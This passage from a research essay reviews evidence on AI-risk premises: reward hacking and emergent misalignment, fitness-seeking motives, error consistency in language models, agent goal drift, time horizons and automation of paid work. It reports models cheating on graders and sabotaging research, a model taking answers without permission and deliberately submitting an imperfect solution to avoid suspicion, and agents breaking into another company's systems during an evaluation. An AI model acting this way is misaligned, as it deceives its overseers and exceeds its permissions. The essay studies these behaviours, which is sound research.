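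The success of inoculation prompting suggests that cheating led to wider misbehaviour only when the model understood that cheating was not allowed. Cheating in that case may strengthen a general tendency to act badly, whereas cheating with permission is only following instructions. Reward-seeking would not explain the wider misbehaviour very well, because sabotaging a research project earns no reward. The study therefore supports the mismatch premise in a different way, since training with a flawed grader can give a model aims that the designers did not want and the grader did not reward.

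Later attempts with open models found weaker effects. In one, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute found that misbehaviour spread in some of their models. One of the worst was a small version of Olmo that had learned about cheating from synthetic documents. Models that learned about cheating from prompts produced the most flagrant examples, although some of those trained on documents misbehaved more often. But the rates were low on every test except one called Frame Colleague. Inoculation also seemed to fail, since a prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. After a reader pointed to the low rates and wide margins of error, Golechha and colleagues agreed that they could conclude little from the inoculation result.

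In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reports that it struggled even to train models to cheat. It tried many variations in the tasks and settings, but the models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly or not at all. They did so readily only when the researchers told them to look for exploits, which EleutherAI judged too unlike real training to be informative. The Llama models were also much worse at finding exploits when asked to.

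Capability may explain much of this. A model cannot learn from the rewards of cheating until it has cheated at least once, and weaker models seldom find a way to. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore gave their model information about how to cheat. Without such help, some versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading program in up to a third of attempts on the tests for reward-seeking. If this explanation is right, null results on small open models are poor evidence about large ones. It would also mean that independent researchers have difficulty checking the most worrying findings, because the models that produced them belong to a few companies.

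### Good behaviour that spreads

Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to new situations, which is the best experimental evidence against the mismatch premise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. After this training, the models almost never misbehaved in a separate test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on documents about the constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

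Giving advice about a dilemma is quite different from facing it, so the improvement is hard to explain as practice for the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on cases that resembled the test, which raised the models' scores on it but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits. Explaining the reasons for good behaviour thus seems to have worked better than rewarding examples of it. If so, developers can influence how a model behaves in situations far from its training, and the theorems that treat that behaviour as random describe trained models poorly.

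OpenAI has reported a similar result from reinforcement learning. It rewarded models in realistic situations for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and their behaviour improved on many tests outside the training material. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, for 100 rounds of 512 attempts each. Its behaviour improved on general alignment tests and in subject areas left out of training, and assigning it a hostile persona became less likely to make it behave badly. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

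Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how well good training generalises. Jack Lindsey (2026), in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that one kind of training generalised and another did not, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical.

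Reward-seeking makes all of this evidence harder to interpret. A model that has learned to recognise what graders reward will also do well on tests of good behaviour, so a high score could mean that training changed the model's aims or that it made the model better at guessing what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues, where alignment training carried over significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Measuring the grader gap before and after training like Anthropic's would help distinguish the two explanations. If the training had changed the model's aims, the model should stay honest even after learning that the grader rewards dishonesty.

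### From wanting a high score to wanting control

A model that pursues a high score has a different goal from its developers, so it satisfies the mismatch premise, but not necessarily the power premise. Carlsmith's conditions for dangerous power-seeking include pursuing results over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A model that pursues only its score on the present task has no goal beyond that task. It has no reason to copy itself to another machine unless doing so would raise the score, and no reason to avoid being shut down afterwards.

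A reward-seeking model can behave well when it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91 per cent of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A company that could grade everything accurately would get good behaviour from a reward-seeker, much as an employer gets good work from someone who cares only about the bonus.

Reward-seeking starts to cause trouble when people cannot grade work accurately, and much of the most valuable work is hard to grade accurately. If people cannot tell a sound ten-year research plan from one that only looks sound, a reward-seeker will produce whichever is easier. It may also interfere with the grading. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately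 imperfect solution, on the grounds that a perfect one would "look suspicious". In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems, apparently in part to find out how the evaluation was scored.

A short horizon is also less reassuring when tasks are long. A model that fixes a bug gets its score in minutes, but an agent that runs a business might get its score at the end of a year, which is long enough for money, influence and continued operation to help raise it. Under the deployment premise, owners will hand over longer and longer tasks. A model that seeks a high score could then seek power as well, even if it never has goals beyond the current task.

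Researchers also disagree about whether today's models want reward in a strong sense. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect another aim. The second kind is more dangerous because it has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect that aim. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that the cheating seen so far does not show that models pursue reward itself. One commenter largely agreed and doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward signal if it could. The commenter thought that o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of coding work and that this desire probably does not extend much further, but still expected reinforcement learning to become unsafe if the tendency grew stronger.

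Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the question from reward to everything training selects for. By analogy with evolution, a motive is fit if the behaviour it produces causes training to preserve and strengthen that motive. A high score changes the model's parameters to favour whatever produced the score, and the resulting model may go on to influence the world through millions of conversations. A motive aimed at any point in this sequence could be fit. One model might seek the score, another might seek to have training strengthen its present tendencies, and a third might seek influence once it is in use. All three would try to score well in training.

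Redwood Research sees no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the other motives in this family, some of which are much more dangerous. A model that wants influence has an aim that extends past every task, which gives it a lasting reason to gain power and avoid correction. A large grader gap cannot rule this out, since such a model would also follow the grader for as long as the grader determined its future. But Redwood also considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. If inoculation prompting or better graders let a well-meaning model score almost as well as one that games the grader, training creates little pressure to replace the first with the second.

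Some early evidence shows models looking beyond the current task. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training material. In some transcripts it considered that misbehaving now could make misbehaviour more likely later, and factored this into its decision. It did so unprompted, on tasks that did not mention training. In these examples the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought matched its developers' wishes, so its reasoning favoured good behaviour. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals.

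## Experiments on whether failures are consistent or random

An AI system with an unwanted aim can carry out a long harmful plan only if it pursues that aim steadily. If each attempt goes wrong in a different way, the mistakes are unlikely to add up to such a plan. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, written through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' failures are consistent or random, and whether this changes as models grow and tasks get harder. The title comes from a 2023 blog post by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who conjectured that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

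### Two ways to be wrong equally often

The method comes from statistics. Researchers run a model many times on the same task. Bias is the distance between its average result and the right one, and variance is how widely the separate attempts scatter around that average. Then

error = bias² + variance, and

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time. A value of 1 means its average result is right and all the error comes from scatter. For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

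To see how their measure works for coding tasks, suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and let q be the share of attempts that pass a given test. The squared bias for that test is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q), and both are then averaged over the ten tests. Model A passes the same eight tests every time and always fails the other two, so its squared bias is 0.2 and its variance is 0. Model B passes each test in 80 per cent of attempts, and fails different ones each time. Its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Both models have a total error of 0.2, but error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is 0 for A and 0.8 for B. Running the model again after a bad result may therefore help with B but not with A.

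For multiple-choice questions, the main measure uses the probabilities the model gives to the answers. Let y be the distribution that puts all probability on the correct answer, let f be the model's distribution on one attempt, and let f̄ be the geometric mean of f across attempts, rescaled to add up to 1. The bias term is KL(y ‖ f̄) and the variance is the average of KL(f̄ ‖ f), where KL is the same divergence as in the theorem on safe objectives.

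### Results by length, size and difficulty

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They collected at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software bugs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also varied the worked examples in the prompt for the science and general-knowledge questions, which accounts for some of the scatter in those results.

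The clearest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. It also rose on coding tasks as the number of actions grew. Among the Qwen3 models, the rise was nearly identical at every size, even though the larger models were more accurate. Some safety questions had no fixed answer options, so the researchers measured only how much the answers differed, which generally also grew with reasoning length. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

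The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest group error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 family showed no rise in error-incoherence.

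Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to act as optimisers. They recorded 20,000 runs of a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict its next step. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own. As model size increased, the models ended up nearer the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

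That inference is weak. The models were trained only on examples of pursuing the right objective, so they had little opportunity to learn a wrong one, and the smaller models' bias shows a lack of skill. The models also always produced their most probable output, so the variance comes from different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained it to have. In a summary for a wider audience, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. They don't regard such a system as safe. They also think their results make reward hacking and badly chosen training goals relatively more important, because a model trained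 on a flawed score would make consistent errors.

They believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind. The experiment therefore leaves out the case that matters most to the mismatch premise, in which the training score differs from what people want. Errors in that case can be very consistent. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 87 per cent of attempts when the grader rewarded doing so. If keeping the promise counts as passing a test, its error-incoherence is only 0.13.

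### What the score rewards and penalises

On the coding measure, error-incoherence rises as a model improves, while a rock, which does the same thing every time, counts as perfectly coherent. On a single test, variance divided by error is q(1 − q)/(1 − q), which equals the pass rate, q. A model that passes half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, and one that passes 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the point with a model that has tiny variance and even smaller bias. Nearly all of its error is "incoherent", but it almost never errs, so its high score is no reason to think it would fail to carry out a plan.

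Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a similar problem with the multiple-choice measure. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original paper's code.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
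| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets a worse score than one that answers at random. When the most common answer is correct, the bias term almost vanishes, so even a single wrong answer counts almost entirely as variance. This applies most directly to the open-weight models, which answered with a single letter. The OpenAI and Anthropic models gave a probability for each option, but Hägele and colleagues report that both formats gave similar results.

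Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the three open-weight families on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. These included how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, also on the science questions. Larger models were therefore more consistent even where their error-incoherence was higher, which removes most of the support for the claim that scale makes models less coherent on hard questions.

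The finding about reasoning length is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce the score, but the score went up.

Inconsistent answers can also have harmless causes. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent. A question may have two reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the answers. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made models choose between saving the lives of people from different nations. The models picked each nation with some probability, as if they had weak preferences, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Sonnet 4's changing answers about disconnection might similarly reflect indifference.

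The hardest case for the measure is a system that hides its aims. Such a system would answer correctly during tests, and its few errors would be accidental, so its error-incoherence could be near 1. A well-meaning system with the same rate of accidental errors would get the same score. One commenter on the LessWrong post defended the measure by arguing that a highly capable system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, like the game-playing program that ran to the right and ignored the coin. Scattered errors would then be evidence that a system is not of this kind. The argument is reasonable when the wrong goal affects behaviour during the test, but a system that hides its goal would keep it from doing so.

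One of the original researchers replied to the post, saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" and describes the relationship with size more cautiously.

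### Short and long answers to the same question

Longer reasoning may just be a sign that a question is harder. Another commenter thought the main result was obvious, because harder tasks lead to more slips and there is no reason to expect a wrong aim to appear more often on them.

Hägele and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. For each science question, they split a model's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. On the coding tasks, attempts with more actions also had higher error-incoherence and similar scores. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

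The comparison still does not show that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent. Confusion may cause both the long attempt and the odd answer. A long chain of reasoning can also justify more of the available answers than a short one. When the researchers deliberately gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself caused the incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it, so unusually long reasoning is probably more a symptom of a model's difficulties than a cause of them.

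Averaging several of o4-mini's answers also reduced variance, in inverse proportion to the number averaged, as statistical theory predicts. But averaging cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025, so the models they tested are more than a year older than current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment on the newest models, but several groups have since measured consistency in other ways.

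Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models six attempts at each of 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, failed 2.2 per cent of single attempts, and its average chance of failing four attempts in a row was 2.1 per cent, so nearly all of its few errors were consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest, failed 31.3 per cent of single attempts, and its average chance of failing four in a row was 16.4 per cent, so about half of its errors came from questions that it sometimes got right. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that scale makes errors on easy tasks more consistent. More reasoning effort also made most models more reliable.

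A consistent error need not come from a wrong aim, however. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of the wrong answers to faulty visual perception. A model that always counts three mugs where there are four is misperceiving the image rather than pursuing a different goal. Hägele and colleagues' definition of bias includes such errors, so even a very low error-incoherence would not show that a model was misaligned.

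Graham and colleagues looked for contradictions that are harder to excuse. They asked models 175 short questions, many about serious matters, such as whether it is all right to drive after four beers. They collected 20 answers to each question and had another model sort them into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models that other researchers had deliberately misaligned by training them on narrow sets of bad examples contradicted themselves far more. One that had learned to write insecure code described itself as five incompatible characters. Experiments on such models may therefore be a poor guide to a system that steadily pursues one wrong aim. But the questions were short, and most of the ordinary models answered without extended reasoning, so the test provides little evidence about long tasks.

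Agents are less consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on office-assistant and customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Scores were low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways.

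*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points to another explanation for high variance on long tasks. Across 23,392 runs with ten models, success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones. The four models that did best on very long tasks became much more variable as tasks grew longer, while the weaker ones failed uniformly. Results vary most when a model succeeds about half the time, so high variance on long tasks may mean that they are at the current limit of a model's ability. If so, variance on those tasks would shrink as models improved.

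### Whether agents hold on to a goal

Researchers can test goal-directedness more directly by giving an agent a goal and checking whether the agent keeps to it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents running a simulated investment fund to maximise profit, while others sent messages pressing them to favour companies with low emissions. They measured drift mainly by the share of money in stocks that did not fit the assigned goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models hardly drifted.

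The researchers then had these models take over from an older one, GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. Several continued to drift. Some recognised the correct goal but still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. An error that begins by chance can therefore become consistent once it is part of the record an agent works from. Error-incoherence does not measure this, because it compares separate attempts rather than the steps within one attempt.

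Some agents also stop too early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that failures like these may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grid mazes and compared each move with the best available one. The model chose worse and more varied moves as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. They also decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, and the model's moves broadly fitted that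 map. Some of its wrong moves may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map of the maze.

Other mistakes followed a pattern. When the researchers put a useless key in the maze, 75 per cent of the model's wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one passed a key, the model collected the key in about two thirds of attempts. An agent can therefore pursue its assigned goal, make random mistakes and be consistently drawn towards something else in the same task.

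### Optimisation and accidents at scale

Error-incoherence describes only a system's failures, whereas the optimisation premise is about systems that do valuable work well. A system that steers to the right result in 99 attempts out of 100 and fails haphazardly in the other is probably a good optimiser, despite its high error-incoherence. The experiment gives some evidence that the models of mid-2025, when they failed at long tasks, were mostly not pursuing a single wrong result, but much less evidence about systems that can finish such tasks.

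Those systems will need to be more reliable. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success and any mistake ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step plan almost never does. At 99.99 per cent per step, the 1,000-step plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but that takes persistence, which Barnett and Gillen argued makes a system both useful and dangerous. Menon and colleagues note that agents' inability to keep pursuing a goal over long periods currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation.

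A system also doesn't have to be perfectly coherent to be powerful. Hägele and colleagues include a small survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. A commenter on the LessWrong post agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is also far more capable.

Random failures could also do great harm. If AI systems performed a billion tasks a day and one in a hundred million ended in a serious accident, there would be ten serious accidents every day. Most would be local, and a system that had made a random mistake would have no reason to obstruct an investigation. These accidents would therefore be much easier to correct than the power-seeking in the main argument. They would become a global catastrophe only if a single mistake had enormous reach, as it could in a system controlling nuclear weapons,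 or if many systems failed at the same time.

Systems could fail together more easily than the word "random" implies. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies often got the same questions wrong, and 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle. If banks, hospitals and power companies all used similar models, one unusual event could cause the same mistake in all of them. This route to catastrophe would depend on the capability and deployment premises and on people failing to correct the problem in time, but it would not require any system to have the wrong goals or seek power.

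## Records of general systems doing paid work

How far such failures could spread depends on how much work organisations have handed to AI systems. Researchers can now measure fairly well how much paid work general systems can do, but they know much less about how much of it people hand over.

### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on complete jobs that human professionals had already done. Most of the jobs came from samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring remote workers. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

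An agent receives the client's written brief and the files it needs, and does the work. A trained evaluator compares the result with the professional's version and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, so they ask for an overall judgement instead. Evaluators agree with one another more than 94 per cent of the time.

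The best agent scored 2.5 per cent on the index in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, reported much higher scores in 2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores.

| System | Reported by | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | Mazeika and colleagues | 2.5% |
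| GPT-5.5 | Center for AI Safety | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Center for AI Safety | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Center for AI Safety | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 41.3% |

Some of the rise came from the stronger scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety gave the newer models. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Chance explains little of the rise. The researchers score models on 230 projects that they keep private, so 41.3 per cent is about 95 projects, and luck in the choice of projects could shift the figure by roughly six points either way.

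The automation rate gives equal weight to cheap and expensive projects, so Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much the total cost would fall if a buyer used the cheapest method that worked for each project. Suppose a buyer needs a $200 logo and a $1,000 animation, and an agent makes an acceptable logo for $20 but fails at the animation. The automation rate is 50 per cent, but the total cost falls by only 15 per cent, from $1,200 to $1,020. The buyer also has to work out which attempt failed, without a professional's version for comparison.

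The index is a poor sample of the whole economy because it leaves out physical work, projects that need conversation with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the writer Ethan Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, but adds that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. No system yet meets the capability premise, which is about most valuable work. But a sixteenfold rise in about a year makes it much harder to argue that such a system is out of reach.

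A high automation rate, like a high score in training, is no evidence about a system's aims, because evaluators look only at the finished files. The projects are also bounded jobs with a clear end, much like Drexler's services. Sales figures and every other record of paid work also give no evidence about aims. These records bear on the capability and deployment premises, but a company could automate all its office work without learning whether the optimisation or mismatch premise was true.

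### Tasks that take a person a week

Another way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks that a system can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

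P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may take far less time than the person.

In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a newer model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 20 November METR updated its measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks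 that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow tenfold each year, and would reach a month of work by the middle of 2027 and a year of work by the second half of 2028.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for paid work. If β were 0.8, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 86 per cent of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person less than eight minutes. An owner can still use the model for week-long tasks if failures do little harm and are easy to spot, as is often the case in software. If a failure could black out a city, the owner would need to limit the model to tasks closer to eight minutes long.

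The horizon is also a rough number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. If the estimates of those times were systematically wrong by as much as one person normally differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

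The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, but above half an hour difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons look less impressive, but it's no reason to dismiss the recent growth, which has all been in the range where longer tasks are harder.

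A more serious doubt is that METR's measure works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reports METR's new measurements, therefore has a well-supported trend for checkable tasks but only scattered results for tasks that require judgement.

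The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the best two models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. Work at that level can save a colleague hours, but the colleague still has to finish it. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

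These results matter for the argument about hard tasks because the systems Barnett and Gillen consider dangerous can direct a long research project past unforeseen obstacles. That requires choosing what to try next, which is the kind of judgement at which current models do worst.

### General models and specialised tools

The capability premise is about general systems, but AI could in principle take over the economy without them. Buyers might prefer separate systems for accounts, contracts and chemistry.

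So far the largest developers have mostly built general systems. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra as a single model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises calendars, researches topics on the internet, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that act through the user's own accounts, so one product can take on whatever the user does online. This matters for the power premise because such an agent doesn't have to acquire access to messages or money that the user has already granted it.

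Protein design is a harder test of generality, because specialised models have dominated it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the company's general models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. To design a protein for one target, a receptor on immune cells, the model first proposed how the two might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and building blocks that would support this interaction.

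The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences that fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, achieved 19 per cent in its original paper, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

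The general models did better at redesigning existing molecules. They wrote 182 new sequences for the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of these bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. In a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. Nobody has yet confirmed this result in a laboratory.

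A company that wanted only the highest success rate for new binding proteins might still choose the specialised model. But a laboratory also has to read papers, choose a target, write code and interpret results, and a general model can do all of this and use the specialised model when needed. In the binding experiment, the general model planned the work and the specialised models did narrow jobs within that plan. The specialised models made the general system more useful, whereas Drexler expected specialised services to make general agents unnecessary.

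Price may keep the strongest general models out of much ordinary work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that many tasks are already not worth the cost of Fable 5.2. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy, and their benchmark covers fields where the strongest models are worth paying for, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and AI research. If they are right, buyers will use the most capable systems for the most consequential work and cheaper ones for the rest. That division fits the deployment premise quite well, because the premise doesn't require expensive models to do routine work.

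### More code than software

Programming has the best records of what happens after people adopt AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. It compares developers who took up AI tools with similar developers by counting commits, the saved changes that make up a programmer's daily work.

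They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines while a person types, raised commits by 40 per cent compared with no AI. With interactive agents, which work alongside a person in conversation, the total rise was 140 per cent. With autonomous agents, which take a task away and return with finished changes, it was 180 per cent. Most of the measured gain came from the first two, in which a person works jointly with the AI, although autonomous agents were newer and developers had had less time to learn to use them.

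The gains were smaller at the stages closer to the customer. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases (finished versions that others can use). Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools led to 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total use of apps did not rise.

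Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and these steps have not sped up as much as the writing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A standard formula from economics shows how strong this effect is. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, output at that elasticity is

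Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A and H both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. If A became infinite, output would still rise by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the result is close to the rise in releases.

Other explanations are possible. Developers may be putting more work into each release, or saving small changes more often because an agent makes it easy. Projects that began this spring may not have reached users yet. None of these explains very well why people do not use apps more. But a new app can replace an older one without adding to total use, and its users may still be better off.

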